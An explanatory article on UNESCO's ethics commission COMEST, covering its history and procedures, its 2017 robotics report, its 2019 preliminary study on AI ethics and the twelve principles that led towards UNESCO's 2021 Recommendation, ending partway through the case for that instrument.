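# UNESCO's COMEST and the Origins of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

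## What COMEST is and how it advises UNESCO

COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, is a group of eighteen independent experts who advise UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, on the ethics of new science and technology. The acronym comes from its French name. Its members have written about fresh water, energy, outer space and nanotechnology. They also wrote a report on robots in 2017 and a preliminary study on artificial intelligence in 2019. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021.

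COMEST's members write reports but cannot make rules. Governments decide what to do with the reports through two bodies. The General Conference, the assembly of all member states, meets every two years and adopts UNESCO's declarations, recommendations and conventions. The Executive Board, a smaller group of states, prepares the General Conference's decisions and oversees UNESCO's programme between sessions. A Director-General heads the Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff.

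### Origins and statutes

By the 1990s UNESCO already had a committee for the ethics of biology and medicine. According to Sydnes, in *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders*, it created COMEST to cover the rest of science partly out of a worry that people would lose trust in science as a whole if nobody attended to its harmful consequences. The General Conference approved COMEST in 1997, according to Briggle's encyclopedia article *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology*, and the Executive Board adopted its statutes on 7 May 1998, so both years appear as its founding date.

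Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the commission advises the organisation on its own programme in the ethics of science and technology, and has four further tasks:

- to be an intellectual forum where people exchange ideas and experience;
- to detect, on the basis of that exchange, the early signs of risk situations;
- to advise decision-makers about those risks;
- to promote dialogue between scientists, decision-makers and the public.

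The statutes give COMEST no research staff and no power to investigate, so the second task, early detection, amounts to well-informed members sharing what they know. The four tasks do not include drafting international norms. UNESCO often describes COMEST as a body set up to formulate ethical principles for decision-makers, and UNESCO (2017) repeats it in an evaluation of its ethics programme, but the description is a later interpretation of the four tasks.

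The Director-General appoints the eighteen members after consulting the academies of science and the UNESCO national commissions in the member states. Members serve in a personal capacity for four years, renewable once, and half the seats turn over every two years. They may come from science, engineering, law, philosophy, culture, religion or politics, and the Director-General must consider geographical spread. The presidents of eleven other bodies have a standing invitation: UNESCO's five intergovernmental science programmes, its two bioethics committees, the international councils for science, for social science, and for philosophy and the human sciences, and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' movement best known for its work on nuclear disarmament. Member states may attend as observers.

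At each ordinary session, held every two years, the members elect a president, two vice-presidents and a rapporteur, who together form the Bureau. The Director-General convenes the sessions, draws up the agenda after consulting the president, approves the rules of procedure and supplies the staff, including the secretary. COMEST is independent in that its members take no instructions from governments, but they depend on the Director-General for their seats. Smedley (2025) records that Khaled El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, became Director-General on 15 November 2025.

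### Chairs and members

Under the statutes, the Director-General picked the first president, Vigdís Finnbogadóttir, a former president of Iceland. UNESCO's *Members of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*, from about 2014, lists a later president, Rajaona Andriamananjara, an economist from Madagascar. One of his vice-chairs, the Canadian philosopher Marie-Hélène Parizeau, later became chair. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, followed in 2019. His employer, the University of Twente, announced that his term was two years and that he had already been an ordinary member for four.

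Philosophers have been well represented on COMEST, and held six of the seventeen filled seats on the 2014 list. Other members included Philippe Busquin, a nuclear physicist and former European commissioner for research; M. Jagannadha Rao, a former chief justice of two Indian high courts; and the Venezuelan anthropologist Hebe Vessuri. Most of the natural scientists were biologists and chemists. Going by the descriptions on the list, no member was a computer scientist, although the report on robots was only about three years away.

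UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) lists eighteen names for 2024–2025, including the Moroccan computer scientist Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni and the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. According to World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, she chaired the expert group that drafted the 2021 Recommendation and was also COMEST's rapporteur.

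Both of them are among ten members whose terms run to the end of 2027. The other eight members' terms ended in 2025, and four of them could not stay because they had already served two terms. The University of Ottawa's *Professor Chidi Oguamanam appointed to UNESCO World Commission on the Ethics* announced one of the new members in August 2026, a law professor who works on intellectual property and Indigenous knowledge and who joined for four years. The announcement does not name the current chair, a position that was up for election again in September 2025.

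### How a report comes about

The commission's report on quantum computing took two years. It is a good worked example because Kettemann (2025), in *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*, dates nearly every step.

1. COMEST put the topic on its work programme for 2024–2025, and at its ordinary session in September 2023 it set up a working group of its own members.
2. The group met online in April and May 2024 to settle the structure, and on 13 May it held a private hearing with outside experts.
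3. It wrote a concept note, a short synopsis of its thinking so far, which the whole commission discussed in Paris that September, partly in public and partly behind closed doors.
4. In February 2025 the group sent its text to specialists for written comments, and it revised the text over the following months.
5. The group presented a final draft at the public part of the next ordinary session. The commission revised it once more and adopted it in private on 17 September 2025.

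Sydnes says that topics can be proposed by members, other UNESCO bodies and international organisations. Several members then draft parts of the report, which the plenary has to turn into one position. One member, the Slovenian Sašo Dolenc, published his proposed part of the quantum text online in Kvarkadabra's *Ethics of Quantum Computing* before the commission had settled the final version. It introduces the physics and lists common myths, surveys the risks, and ends with a practical guide for engineers. Outside experts had commented on the draft, but Dolenc notes that the commission had not yet discussed the guide.

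The results can be rather general. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, reviewed a 70-page UNESCO report on quantum ethics, very probably this one, and remarked that in broad strokes it could have been "a report on the ethics of anything". Downes found the plain account of the physics and the correction of misconceptions most useful, both of which Dolenc's first part covers. Two decades earlier, Briggle saw a related weakness in that a commission with a worldwide remit works at a distance from the local facts that good policy needs. Briggle also thought this remit was the commission's main strength, since it brings ethical debate to countries that have no such commission of their own.

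Since 2021 the commission has worked mostly on emerging technologies. It published a report on the Internet of Things in 2021, one on climate engineering in 2023, and the quantum report in 2025. A study on the ethics of land use was also nearly finished in 2021. Unlike the AI study, none of these has so far led to a UNESCO instrument.

### From a report to a UNESCO instrument

COMEST's statutes require it to give the Director-General a report on its work and its recommendations after each session, and the Director-General must pass the results on to the governing bodies. Neither the Executive Board nor the General Conference has to respond, and a report goes no further unless a government takes it up. Sydnes overstates the reports' standing by writing that they go to the General Conference for discussion and adoption. COMEST adopted the quantum report on its own, and the text carries a notice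 that it does not necessarily represent the views of the member states.

If governments do want to act, UNESCO has three kinds of instrument to offer.

A **convention** is a treaty. The General Conference adopts it by a two-thirds majority, and it binds the states that ratify it. The World Heritage Convention of 1972 is a well-known example.

A **recommendation** sets out norms and invites every state to apply them through its own laws and policies. A simple majority is enough to adopt it, states don't have to ratify it, and it is not binding. UNESCO does ask states to report at intervals on what they have done. For the 1974 Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers, UNESCO's evaluators describe a round of reports every four years. COMEST also attaches recommendations to its own reports, but those are simply advice, not recommendations in this sense.

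A **declaration** states principles but does not require ratification or the reporting procedure. UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and human rights is an example.

The General Conference still uses recommendations for new technology. *Enhancing the right to science* notes that the Conference decided at its late 2023 session to prepare an instrument on neurotechnology. It adopted a Recommendation on the subject two years later, according to For Women in Science's *UNESCO's 43rd General Conference Sets Global Standards for Technology and Ethics* (2025).

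COMEST's advice first went through most of this process on the subject of climate change. The evaluators report that the commission had been pressing for a declaration of ethical principles for several years. Little happened for much of that time, and they judged that its climate work made no effective contribution to the global debate. Then, in late 2015, as the Paris climate conference approached, the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare a text. The Secretariat briefed the Executive Board and drew up a road map. States nominated experts, and the Director-General appointed a temporary drafting group from among them. Governments commented in writing, met to agree a text and sent it to the General Conference, which adopted the declaration in November 2017.

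COMEST supplied the idea for the Recommendation, a different group of experts wrote the first draft, and governments then took over the text. The commission's influence is hard to trace because at least two other groups handle its words before they become a norm. The Recommendation's timing also depended far more on politics outside UNESCO than on COMEST's reports.

The commission's advice can also stall outside UNESCO. Its first major assignment was to study whether scientists should have a code of conduct. It concluded that each discipline should write its own, within an ethical framework from UNESCO. Sydnes, a former president of the international chemists' union, recounts that a group of chemists had a draft ready by 2008, but the union's leaders did not want a traditional code. Attempts to win formal approval for a softer version failed, and the group published that version as a magazine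 article in 2011.

### The two bioethics committees

Besides COMEST, UNESCO has two bioethics committees with confusingly similar names. The International Bioethics Committee, created in 1993, has 36 independent experts on the life sciences and their ethics, appointed by the Director-General. The Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee has 36 member states, elected by the General Conference. It examines the experts' advice and reports its own opinion to the Director-General. UNESCO's evaluators date the Intergovernmental Committee to 1998, while *The global governance of human cloning* gives 1999. The earlier date fits better with COMEST's statutes of May 1998, which already reserve a seat for the Intergovernmental Committee's president.

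COMEST differs from the first committee in subject matter, though the two overlap because many medical questions are also questions about technology. COMEST has no counterpart to the second committee. Bioethics experts can regularly test their drafts on governments, while COMEST's members have only the observers at their own sessions. They told the evaluators that they would like such a forum, but not a copy of the intergovernmental committee, which is expensive to run. A forum of states can also weaken the text. *The global governance of human cloning* links the 2005 bioethics declaration's vague wording on the beginning and end of life to governments bargaining over their interests.

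COMEST's work also had lower priority than bioethics at UNESCO. The organization's budget fell by about 35 per cent after a financial crisis in 2011, and in 2013 the Executive Board graded the bioethics programme A and the ethics of science and technology C. Spending on activities in the ethics of science and technology dropped from $881,262 in 2010–2011 to $125,100 in 2012–2013. The evaluators found that COMEST's experts did hardly any report writing in those years. In 2014 UNESCO merged the secretariats of the three bodies, which saved about 28 per cent of staff time but left the remaining staff overstretched. COMEST and the International Bioethics Committee held joint sessions from 2015, and the evaluators credit these sessions and the change of secretariat with increasing the number and quality of COMEST's reports.

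Many of the people the evaluators interviewed wanted to go further and merge the two expert bodies. The evaluators recommended a road map towards "possible integration". UNESCO's managers replied that joint working groups and joint publications would cost too much, and that members could keep commenting on each other's drafts.

The pandemic led the two committees to publish together anyway, in short statements that took less work to produce. In spring 2020 they issued one to governments on the ethics of the response to COVID-19. In February 2021 they issued another that called for fair access to vaccines worldwide and asked governments and drug companies to treat vaccines as a global public good.

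## How COMEST judges new technologies, and its 2017 report on robots

COMEST usually has to write about a technology before anyone knows how much harm it will do. In March 2005 it adopted a report on how to reason in such cases using the precautionary principle, the idea that people should sometimes act against a danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The Spanish edition is UNESCO's *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005). COMEST used the 2005 report's definition of the principle again in its 2017 report on robots.

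### The precautionary principle

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), the precautionary principle first appeared in German law in the 1970s and has no universally accepted definition. A well-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Hattingh, in a presentation comparing several versions, remarks on the triple negative in this one. COMEST's version, in the English text given in the New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle*, instead creates a duty to act when human activities may lead to "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but ...".

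A harm is "plausible" if there is a scientific reason to worry about it that specialists can't easily refute, though nobody has to put a number on the risk. Dangers that scientists understand well enough to calculate the odds don't count as "uncertain", because ordinary prevention covers them without a special principle. The uncertainty may be about the cause of the harm, or about its size, likelihood or kind.

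Harm to people or the environment is morally unacceptable, in COMEST's definition, if it meets any one of four tests:

- it threatens human life or health;
- it is serious and effectively irreversible;
- it is unfair to present or future generations;
- someone imposes it without properly considering the human rights of the people affected.

These tests are very broad. The first would cover cars and kitchen knives. The condition on action therefore has to limit the principle. COMEST asks for measures in proportion to the seriousness of the possible harm, and for continued research so that governments can revise those measures.

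Critics object that a principle this broad can forbid every option. Suppose a government is considering spraying a new insecticide against malaria. Spraying might poison people, and not spraying might let the disease spread. Both harms are plausible, uncertain and life-threatening, so a strict reading forbids both choices. UNESCO's expert group answered that decision-makers must weigh the good and bad effects of each measure, and the moral implications of inaction as well as action. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but it can also be disproportionate. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008) similarly describes precaution as a strategy for handling uncertainty that doesn't determine the outcome in advance.

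This answer removes the paralysis, but once officials have to weigh everything, the principle no longer determines whether they should spray. It still requires them to take unproven harm seriously, involve the people affected and keep looking for evidence. COMEST's experts accepted this limit when they wrote that the principle is not an algorithm for making decisions.

The definition has lasted fairly well. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists it alongside those of the European Commission and the European Environment Agency, and the OECD has used COMEST's list of the elements common to most versions.

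COMEST also worked on nanotechnology, the engineering of devices a few millionths of a millimetre across, and published policy recommendations on it in 2007. This work led the commission to consider technologies that merge with one another, and gave the later robot report one of its starting points. In that report, COMEST points out that nanorobots raise new problems of privacy and safety because people cannot see them. People can hardly object to a device they don't know is there, so the fourth test of unacceptable harm matters a good deal here.

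### How the robot report began

The idea for COMEST's 2017 report on robots came from the Pugwash movement, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. John Finney stood in for the movement's president, Ambassador Dhanapala, on the commission from 2012 to 2017. COMEST first discussed robots in July 2012. In March 2013 British Pugwash and the University of Birmingham held a seminar on robots in surveillance, policing and war. The commission set up a working group in September 2015 and adopted the finished report on 14 September 2017. The Latvian edition is UNESCO's *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017).

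The 2017 report reflects the Pugwash interest, with 50 of its 266 paragraphs covering military, police and private drones and autonomous weapons, compared with eight on transport.

### What counts as a robot

COMEST doubts that anyone can give a final definition of a robot, and instead describes four typical features. A machine can lack one of them and still be a robot; many factory robots, for example, stay in one place. **Mobility** lets a robot work where people live and work, but also do damage there. In June 2016, a Russian advertising robot got out of a laboratory in Perm and ended up in traffic. **Interactivity** comes from sensors, which collect information, and from moving parts such as arms and grippers. The stronger a care robot is, the worse it can hurt a patient by mistake, and its sensors may record things the patient wanted to keep private. **Communication** now includes speech.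 **Autonomy** means working in the real world for long periods without outside control.

The commission distinguishes deterministic robots, which follow a fixed program, from cognitive robots, which learn from experience and adjust their own algorithms. A deterministic robot can be very autonomous, but investigators can in principle retrace why it acted. They can only estimate a cognitive robot's behaviour statistically, and the robot may do something disastrous in conditions it wasn't trained for.

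The distinction is less clear than COMEST suggests. Engineers can install a trained, frozen neural network in a robot, which may then always give the same output for the same input. That robot is strictly deterministic, but nobody wrote its rules or can list beforehand everything it will do. For ethics and law, whether people can check a machine's behaviour in advance matters more than whether it is still learning.

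### Responsibility and moral status

If a robot injures someone, the designer, programmer, manufacturer, seller and user may all have contributed. COMEST worries that nobody will really take responsibility when so many people share it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Blaming the engineers for everything would be unfair, because users can hack or misuse a robot and technologies often have effects that nobody planned. The typewriter, for example, started as an aid for people with poor sight and went on to transform office work.

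COMEST offers two ways to maintain responsibility. Developers can try to predict a robot's effects as well as possible, or they can treat its introduction as a small, closely monitored social experiment. COMEST cites Peter-Paul Verbeek, who was then a member, for the first approach. His thinking also appears in COMEST's suggestion that robots shape what people do without being full agents themselves. On this view, the useful question about a care robot is how it changes care.

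A technology can also change the values that people use to judge it. COMEST's example is the contraceptive pill, which loosened the link between sex and reproduction and so made room for new views of sexuality, including homosexuality. Care robots might likewise change what people expect from care. This is difficult for any ethics commission, because its standards may look dated by the time the technology has spread. It is another reason for COMEST to favour small experiments over prediction alone.

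COMEST bases its advice on seven values and principles: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, doing no harm, responsibility, doing good, and justice. Human responsibility connects them all. In its view, only people have dignity, no matter how human a robot looks or how well it learns. Autonomy includes the right to refuse to be monitored by a robot. Under justice, COMEST discusses unemployment, discrimination through data, and sexual stereotypes in robot design.

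COMEST writes that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which forbid a robot to injure a human being, still hold as a statement of the principle of doing no harm. This is an odd slip, because the report earlier records the usual view among machine ethics researchers that these laws are too general and may contradict one another.

COMEST considers three grounds on which a robot could have moral status, meaning that it would matter morally for its own sake. The first is rationality. Robots have some rationality, but they lack other marks of a person, such as free will and self-awareness. The second is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which existing robots lack. The third is relationships with people, but people who feel attached to robots, such as the soldiers who have wept over destroyed bomb-disposal robots, may simply be projecting. COMEST adds that objects without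 moral status can still deserve protection for their meaning, as UNESCO's heritage sites do.

The Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *UNESCO science experts explore robots' rights* reproduces a news story about the 2016 draft. The story highlighted the draft's statement that "one should not exclude the possibility of future robots' sentience", emotions and moral status. The final text keeps this remark and also mentions at least some form of moral rights. Both versions only leave the possibility open and state plainly that no robot yet has feelings, so the headline about robots' rights gave the remark too much weight.

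COMEST also mentions a proposal to make the most advanced robots "electronic persons" in law, so that they could be liable for damage. It appeared in the 2016 draft of what became the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). COMEST takes no position on the proposal, but insists that people cannot hand ethical responsibility to robots. UNESCO's member states went further in 2021 and rejected legal personality for AI.

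### Matching robots to rules

The commission's own contribution is a table that connects the way a robot decides with the people who answer for it and the rules that should apply. In slightly simplified form it looks like this:

| How the robot decides | Human involvement | Technology | Who is responsible | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It picks from a fixed set of options by strict criteria | People write the criteria into a legal framework | Deterministic algorithms and robots | Manufacturer | Standards and national or international law |
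| It picks from a range of options, with some flexibility, under a preset policy | People delegate the decision to the robot | AI algorithms and cognitive robots | Designer, manufacturer, seller and user | Codes of practice and the precautionary principle |
| It decides together with a person | A person controls the robot's decisions | A person can take over when the robot could cause serious harm or death | Human beings | Morality |

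A deterministic robot, such as a welding arm in a car factory, should be easy to regulate. It repeats a fixed program in a fixed setting, often without sensors to detect changes. The manufacturer is therefore responsible, technical standards apply, and workers stay outside a safety zone. Yet the 2017 report acknowledges that factory robots still injure and kill workers, and suggests more training and a better safety culture. These are largely the employer's job, but the report's table doesn't mention employers in its entry for deterministic robots. Newer factory robots also adapt to unexpected changes or work right next to people, where a safety zone is no use.

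A driverless car fits all three descriptions. COMEST wants deterministic algorithms to handle functions such as protecting the user's privacy, so that existing law can cover those functions. The car's driving decisions come from learned algorithms, and COMEST suggests covering their unforeseeable results with something like natural disaster insurance. When a fatal crash is unavoidable, though, COMEST wants the human driver to be responsible, whether the driver decides alone, follows the car's advice or leaves the decision to the car.

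This last part is hard to defend. An unavoidable crash may leave a second or two to react, and a passenger who has stopped watching the road cannot make a considered choice in that time. COMEST recognized this problem elsewhere, warning that the scene on the ground can change during the 1.5 to 4 seconds it takes a signal to reach a remotely piloted drone. It also hoped that driverless cars would give more independence to people who need care, some of whom could not take the wheel at all. The table would hold these passengers responsible for a car they cannot control.

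The table has two more weaknesses. For cognitive robots, COMEST lists four responsible parties but doesn't say how to divide responsibility among them, which brings back the problem of many hands. Where a robot might kill someone, the entry under regulation is only "morality", although COMEST relies heavily on international law when it discusses weapons. The table is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a robot than as a way to decide who is liable.

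### The recommendations

COMEST makes thirteen groups of recommendations. Engineers should have up-to-date codes of ethics and consider values from the start of design. Developers should test new robots in small, closely watched settings, and governments should organise public debate and retrain workers. The commission also asks for attention to gender stereotypes and an assessment of environmental effects, from mining to waste.

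COMEST is stricter about drones. It says that representatives of the public, rather than the police, should write the rules for police drones, and that the police should use them only with a warrant, in an emergency, or when they have a specific reason to expect evidence of a crime. Police drones should carry no weapons, even non-lethal ones. For war, COMEST finds a strong moral principle against killing people with armed robots and recommends that states reconsider the use of armed drones, as they once did with landmines and chemical weapons.

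COMEST defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and attack targets after launch without further human involvement. Some roboticists hope to give them an "ethical governor", a program that would follow the laws of war more reliably than a frightened soldier. COMEST replies that applying those laws requires judgement. For example, there is no fixed way to surrender, so nobody can program a weapon to recognise every attempt. A program also cannot decide how many civilian deaths a military gain would justify. COMEST would object even if engineers solved these problems, because it holds that a machine must never make the decision to kill.

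COMEST's technical objection relied on the limits of machine learning in 2017. It is weaker now because software has become much better at recognising images and handling context. These improvements do not affect the moral objection that a human being has to take the decision.

COMEST's main recommendation on autonomous weapons is to keep human control over weapon systems and the use of force, and it calls on states to determine urgently what kind and degree of control is needed. That wording comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Elsewhere COMEST asks whether states should ban armed drones and autonomous weapons, and it says that using autonomous weapons would break international humanitarian law. A weapon under real human control would not be autonomous by COMEST's definition, so the recommendation does exclude the use of autonomous weapons in practice. It does not ask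 for a ban on developing them, although British Pugwash reports that COMEST recommended "the complete prohibition of the development and use of autonomous weapons". COMEST flatly rejects their use only in policing and security work.

The debate about control continued without much visible influence from COMEST. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross argued for a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon finally does. Human Rights Watch has since called for an international instrument prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or inherently work without meaningful human control.

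Responses to the robot report were mostly friendly and brief. Genethique's *UNESCO’s ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* summarised COMEST's concern that robots "blur the boundaries between human and machine". A speaker at a UNESCO session on the subject told the Social Trends Institute that international bodies were right to develop policy on robots, but worried about hype from Elon Musk and transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings with technology. COMEST shared some of this worry and wrote that extreme positions for and against technology give little guidance about actual robots.

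### The Internet of Things

The 2017 report's last recommendation was that COMEST itself study the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that collect and exchange data. COMEST expected AI to process more and more of this data, with unforeseeable results, and small robots to extend the network by acting as mobile sensors. It published its report on the Internet of Things in 2021, after the 2019 study on AI. The new report extended the commission's work from single machines to networks, where the 2017 table is harder to apply because a thermostat, a phone and a distant server may all contribute to one decision, and their makers may never have dealt with one another.

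## The 2019 study on AI and the decision to write a Recommendation

In August 2018, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. COMEST had been working on the Internet of Things for less than a year. A working group finished the study's text on 26 February 2019, about six months after the request, which is very fast by COMEST's standards. The Spanish edition of the study is in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the paper the Secretariat used to present the idea of an AI instrument to the General Conference.

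### Who asked for the study and who wrote it

Azoulay, a former French culture minister, wanted UNESCO to play a leading role in the debate on AI. In an article that the United Nations (2018) published that December, she called UNESCO the "natural home" for this debate and warned against a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics. She wrote that the discussions could eventually lead to a set of key ethical principles, if member states agreed. So she had some kind of common text in mind before COMEST recommended one, but it isn't clear whether she already wanted a formal instrument when she commissioned the study.

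The study also met a procedural need. UNESCO's rules require the Executive Board to examine a preliminary study of the technical and legal aspects before the General Conference can decide on a new instrument. The Secretariat wrote a short paper for this purpose and attached COMEST's much longer study to it. Both have "preliminary study" in their titles, so they are easy to confuse.

The working group had fifteen members. Ten were appointed members of COMEST, including the two coordinators, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Marie-Hélène Parizeau. John Finney of the Pugwash movement took part as an ex officio member, and Davide Storti was a UNESCO official. Three outside experts brought technical knowledge that COMEST had mostly lacked: John Shawe-Taylor, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI at University College London, and Mark Latonero and Vidushi Marda, who specialize in technology and human rights. The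 group still had too few people from some of the places it wrote about, and only one member, the Senegalese sociologist Abdoulaye Sène, worked in Africa.

### A technology of the mind

COMEST describes AI as a "cognitive technology", meaning that it does work people used to do with their minds. Modern AI learns from very large collections of data, and a few multinational companies have most of the data and computing power. Its output affects which news people read and what advice doctors and judges receive. Verbeek, speaking at the WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), compared AI with writing and the printing press, which changed how people remember and how they do science. COMEST argues that UNESCO should be involved because AI affects all of the organisation's main fields.

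In education, the commission wants schools to teach critical thinking and a basic understanding of AI, and engineers to learn ethics. It also asks what schools are for if machines take over more and more jobs. The difficulty in science is that a model may accurately predict which patients will fall ill but provide no explanation, leaving scientists to decide whether they understand the disease. In culture, COMEST is concerned about small languages, artists' pay and the range of works people get to see. In communication, it wants AI to support free expression and good journalism without spreading false information.

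COMEST also addresses themes that span UNESCO's work. It says AI could help people understand what causes conflicts but must never operate outside human control. It also says African countries should build AI into their development policies and draw on their own cultures and knowledge. On gender, COMEST asks developers to avoid bias in algorithms, training data and decisions. Its sources include the case of a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men for technical jobs.

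Parts of the study's description of AI's abilities are out of date. COMEST contrasts "strong" AI, which is genuinely intelligent and as general as a human being, with "weak" AI, which imitates intelligence and can do only a limited number of narrowly defined tasks. That was a reasonable way to sort the systems of 2019. People now use a single model to write software, translate, draft legal documents and do advanced mathematics. Such a model is plainly not restricted to narrow tasks, whether or not its intelligence is genuine. The study's examples of creative AI have also aged. One of its sources is about the Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project in which a team of specialists used software to produce a new portrait in the painter's style. Anyone can now generate a comparable picture in seconds, which makes COMEST's questions about artists' rights more pressing.

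### The Allegheny example

The clearest case for testing COMEST's ideas is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which officials in the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, have used since 2016. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, the software searches the county's records on the family and calculates a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of serious trouble later, such as the child being placed in foster care. A staff member sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator.

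The main problem is that the county has much more information about parents who have used public benefits or public drug treatment than about parents who paid a private clinic. A poor family can therefore look riskier than a rich one that behaves the same way. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, the tool's best-known critic, argues that it confuses poverty with bad parenting. The software also learns from what the authorities did in earlier cases, not from which children came to harm. If officials used to investigate some neighbourhoods more than others, the model may reproduce that pattern.

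COMEST advises that in such cases people should evaluate and control the decision, and that AI should not make structural inequalities worse. The county follows the first part, at least formally, because a person makes the final choice, but this is weak protection if that person has ten minutes and the score is 19. The second part is harder to meet because the bias comes from which families appear in the records, and even careful staff cannot see the families who are missing.

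### The twelve principles

The study ends with a list of principles that COMEST thought a UNESCO instrument could contain. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a background paper for the experts who drafted the instrument, reproduces them with COMEST's explanations. In shortened form they are:

- Human rights: AI should comply with international human rights standards.
- Inclusiveness: it should avoid bias, allow for diversity and not create a new digital divide.
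- Flourishing: it should improve the quality of life.
- Autonomy: people should control AI at all times.
- Explainability: AI should give some insight into how it works.
- Transparency: the data used for training should be transparent.
- Awareness and literacy: citizens need a basic understanding of algorithms and AI.
- Responsibility: developers and companies should consider ethics when they develop autonomous systems.
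- Accountability: it should be possible to establish who answers for what an AI system decides or does.
- Democracy: people should develop and use AI in line with democratic principles.
- Good governance: governments should report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security.
- Sustainability: developers should weigh the benefits of AI against the environmental cost of producing and running it.

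Some of the principles are much stricter than others. Anyone can check whether a government has published a report on police use of AI, but almost any company could claim that its product improves quality of life. COMEST also doesn't rank the principles or explain what to do when two of them conflict.

Privacy is not on the list, although it was one of the seven values in COMEST's robot report two years earlier. The first principle covers it indirectly, as a human right, and the Secretariat's paper lists it among the main challenges of AI. The omission is still surprising, because UNESCO's background paper cites a comparison by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that found privacy in 97 per cent of the documents on AI principles it examined. The omission also creates a problem for the transparency principle. The Allegheny tool relies on records of drug treatment and time in jail, and a county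 that made these records public would do the families a good deal of harm. Outside auditors can inspect such records in confidence, but COMEST's one-line principle does not distinguish between confidential inspection and public disclosure.

COMEST mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity, only once, when it notes in the introduction that public thinkers such as Stephen Hawking have feared AI for this reason. The demand for constant human control is relevant to this risk, but COMEST does not discuss how people would keep control of a system more capable than they are.

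### What critics said about the wording

Most of the published criticism is about terms. The sharpest comes from UNESCO itself, in the April 2020 background paper.

The paper separates two common meanings of "responsibility", which are causing a result and being liable for its consequences. COMEST's principle covers neither, because COMEST only asks developers to take ethics into account. The background paper remarks that COMEST "somewhat departs from common use". Suppose a faulty score leads the county to separate a child from its parents. The developers may have met COMEST's principle by thinking hard about ethics, but the parents would still not know whom to sue. COMEST leaves that problem to its separate principle of accountability, where it asks for arrangements but doesn't say what they should be.

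The paper also questions human control "at all times". Such control is sometimes impossible, and a note beside the principle adds that it could even be harmful. Automatic emergency brakes in a car, for example, are useful because they don't wait for the driver. The paper suggests working out the conditions for meaningful control. This is better than COMEST's absolute rule, which engineers would have to break or reinterpret whenever a machine must react faster than a person.

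UNESCO's paper criticizes the usual treatment of gender as well. Many texts discuss gender only as a problem of biased data, whereas the paper also calls for more women among AI developers, researchers and company leaders. COMEST's short statement on gender is likewise limited to biased data, and none of the twelve principles mentions women.

Amandeep Singh Gill, who ran the secretariat of a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, raised a more basic objection at the session where Verbeek presented the study. He called it "a leap of hubris" to speak of creating artificial intelligence when nobody understands human intelligence. Gill was criticising the term in general, and preferred "extended intelligence". Most of his objection does not apply to COMEST's working definition, which refers only to machines that imitate certain functions of human intelligence.

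### Other lists of principles

Three other organisations published influential principles within months of the study. IEEE, the international engineers' association, released the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in March 2019. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI in April, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May. The table compares these principles with COMEST's on the points where they differ most.

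| Subject | COMEST | OECD | EU expert group | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Required at all times | Safeguards that suit the context | Human agency and oversight | No separate principle |
| Privacy | No separate principle | Part of human-centred values | Separate requirement, with data governance | People's control over their own data |
| Safety | No separate principle | Separate principle, with robustness and security | Separate requirement, with technical robustness | Partly covered by effectiveness and awareness of misuse |
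| Environment | Separate principle | Part of inclusive growth and well-being | Separate requirement, with social well-being | No separate principle |
| Democracy | Separate principle | Part of human-centred values | Part of social well-being | No separate principle |
| Public understanding of AI | Separate principle | Part of transparency | No separate requirement | No separate principle |

COMEST paid more attention than the others to citizens and the environment, but it was weaker on engineering. The other three call in some form for systems that work reliably and resist misuse, while COMEST has no principle on safety. The omission is odd because the commission's earlier report on robots had treated doing no harm as a basic value.

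All four lists include human rights, transparency and accountability, but this agreement is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it looks, because the groups knew one another's work. Hagit Messer-Yaron and Javier Juárez Mojica co-wrote COMEST's study. Messer-Yaron also sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative, and Juárez Mojica belonged to the OECD's expert group. UNESCO itself was an observer at the EU group and a member of the OECD group.

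### The case for a Recommendation

COMEST advised UNESCO to prepare a Recommendation, under which states report periodically, instead of a Declaration. The Secretariat adopted this advice, and the case made in the two texts together rests on four premises.

Because AI crosses borders, the Secretariat concludes that lasting solutions can only be found at the global level. This goes too far, since the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a regional law that also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A global text is still useful for the many countries that lack such market power and have little say in the rules that others write.

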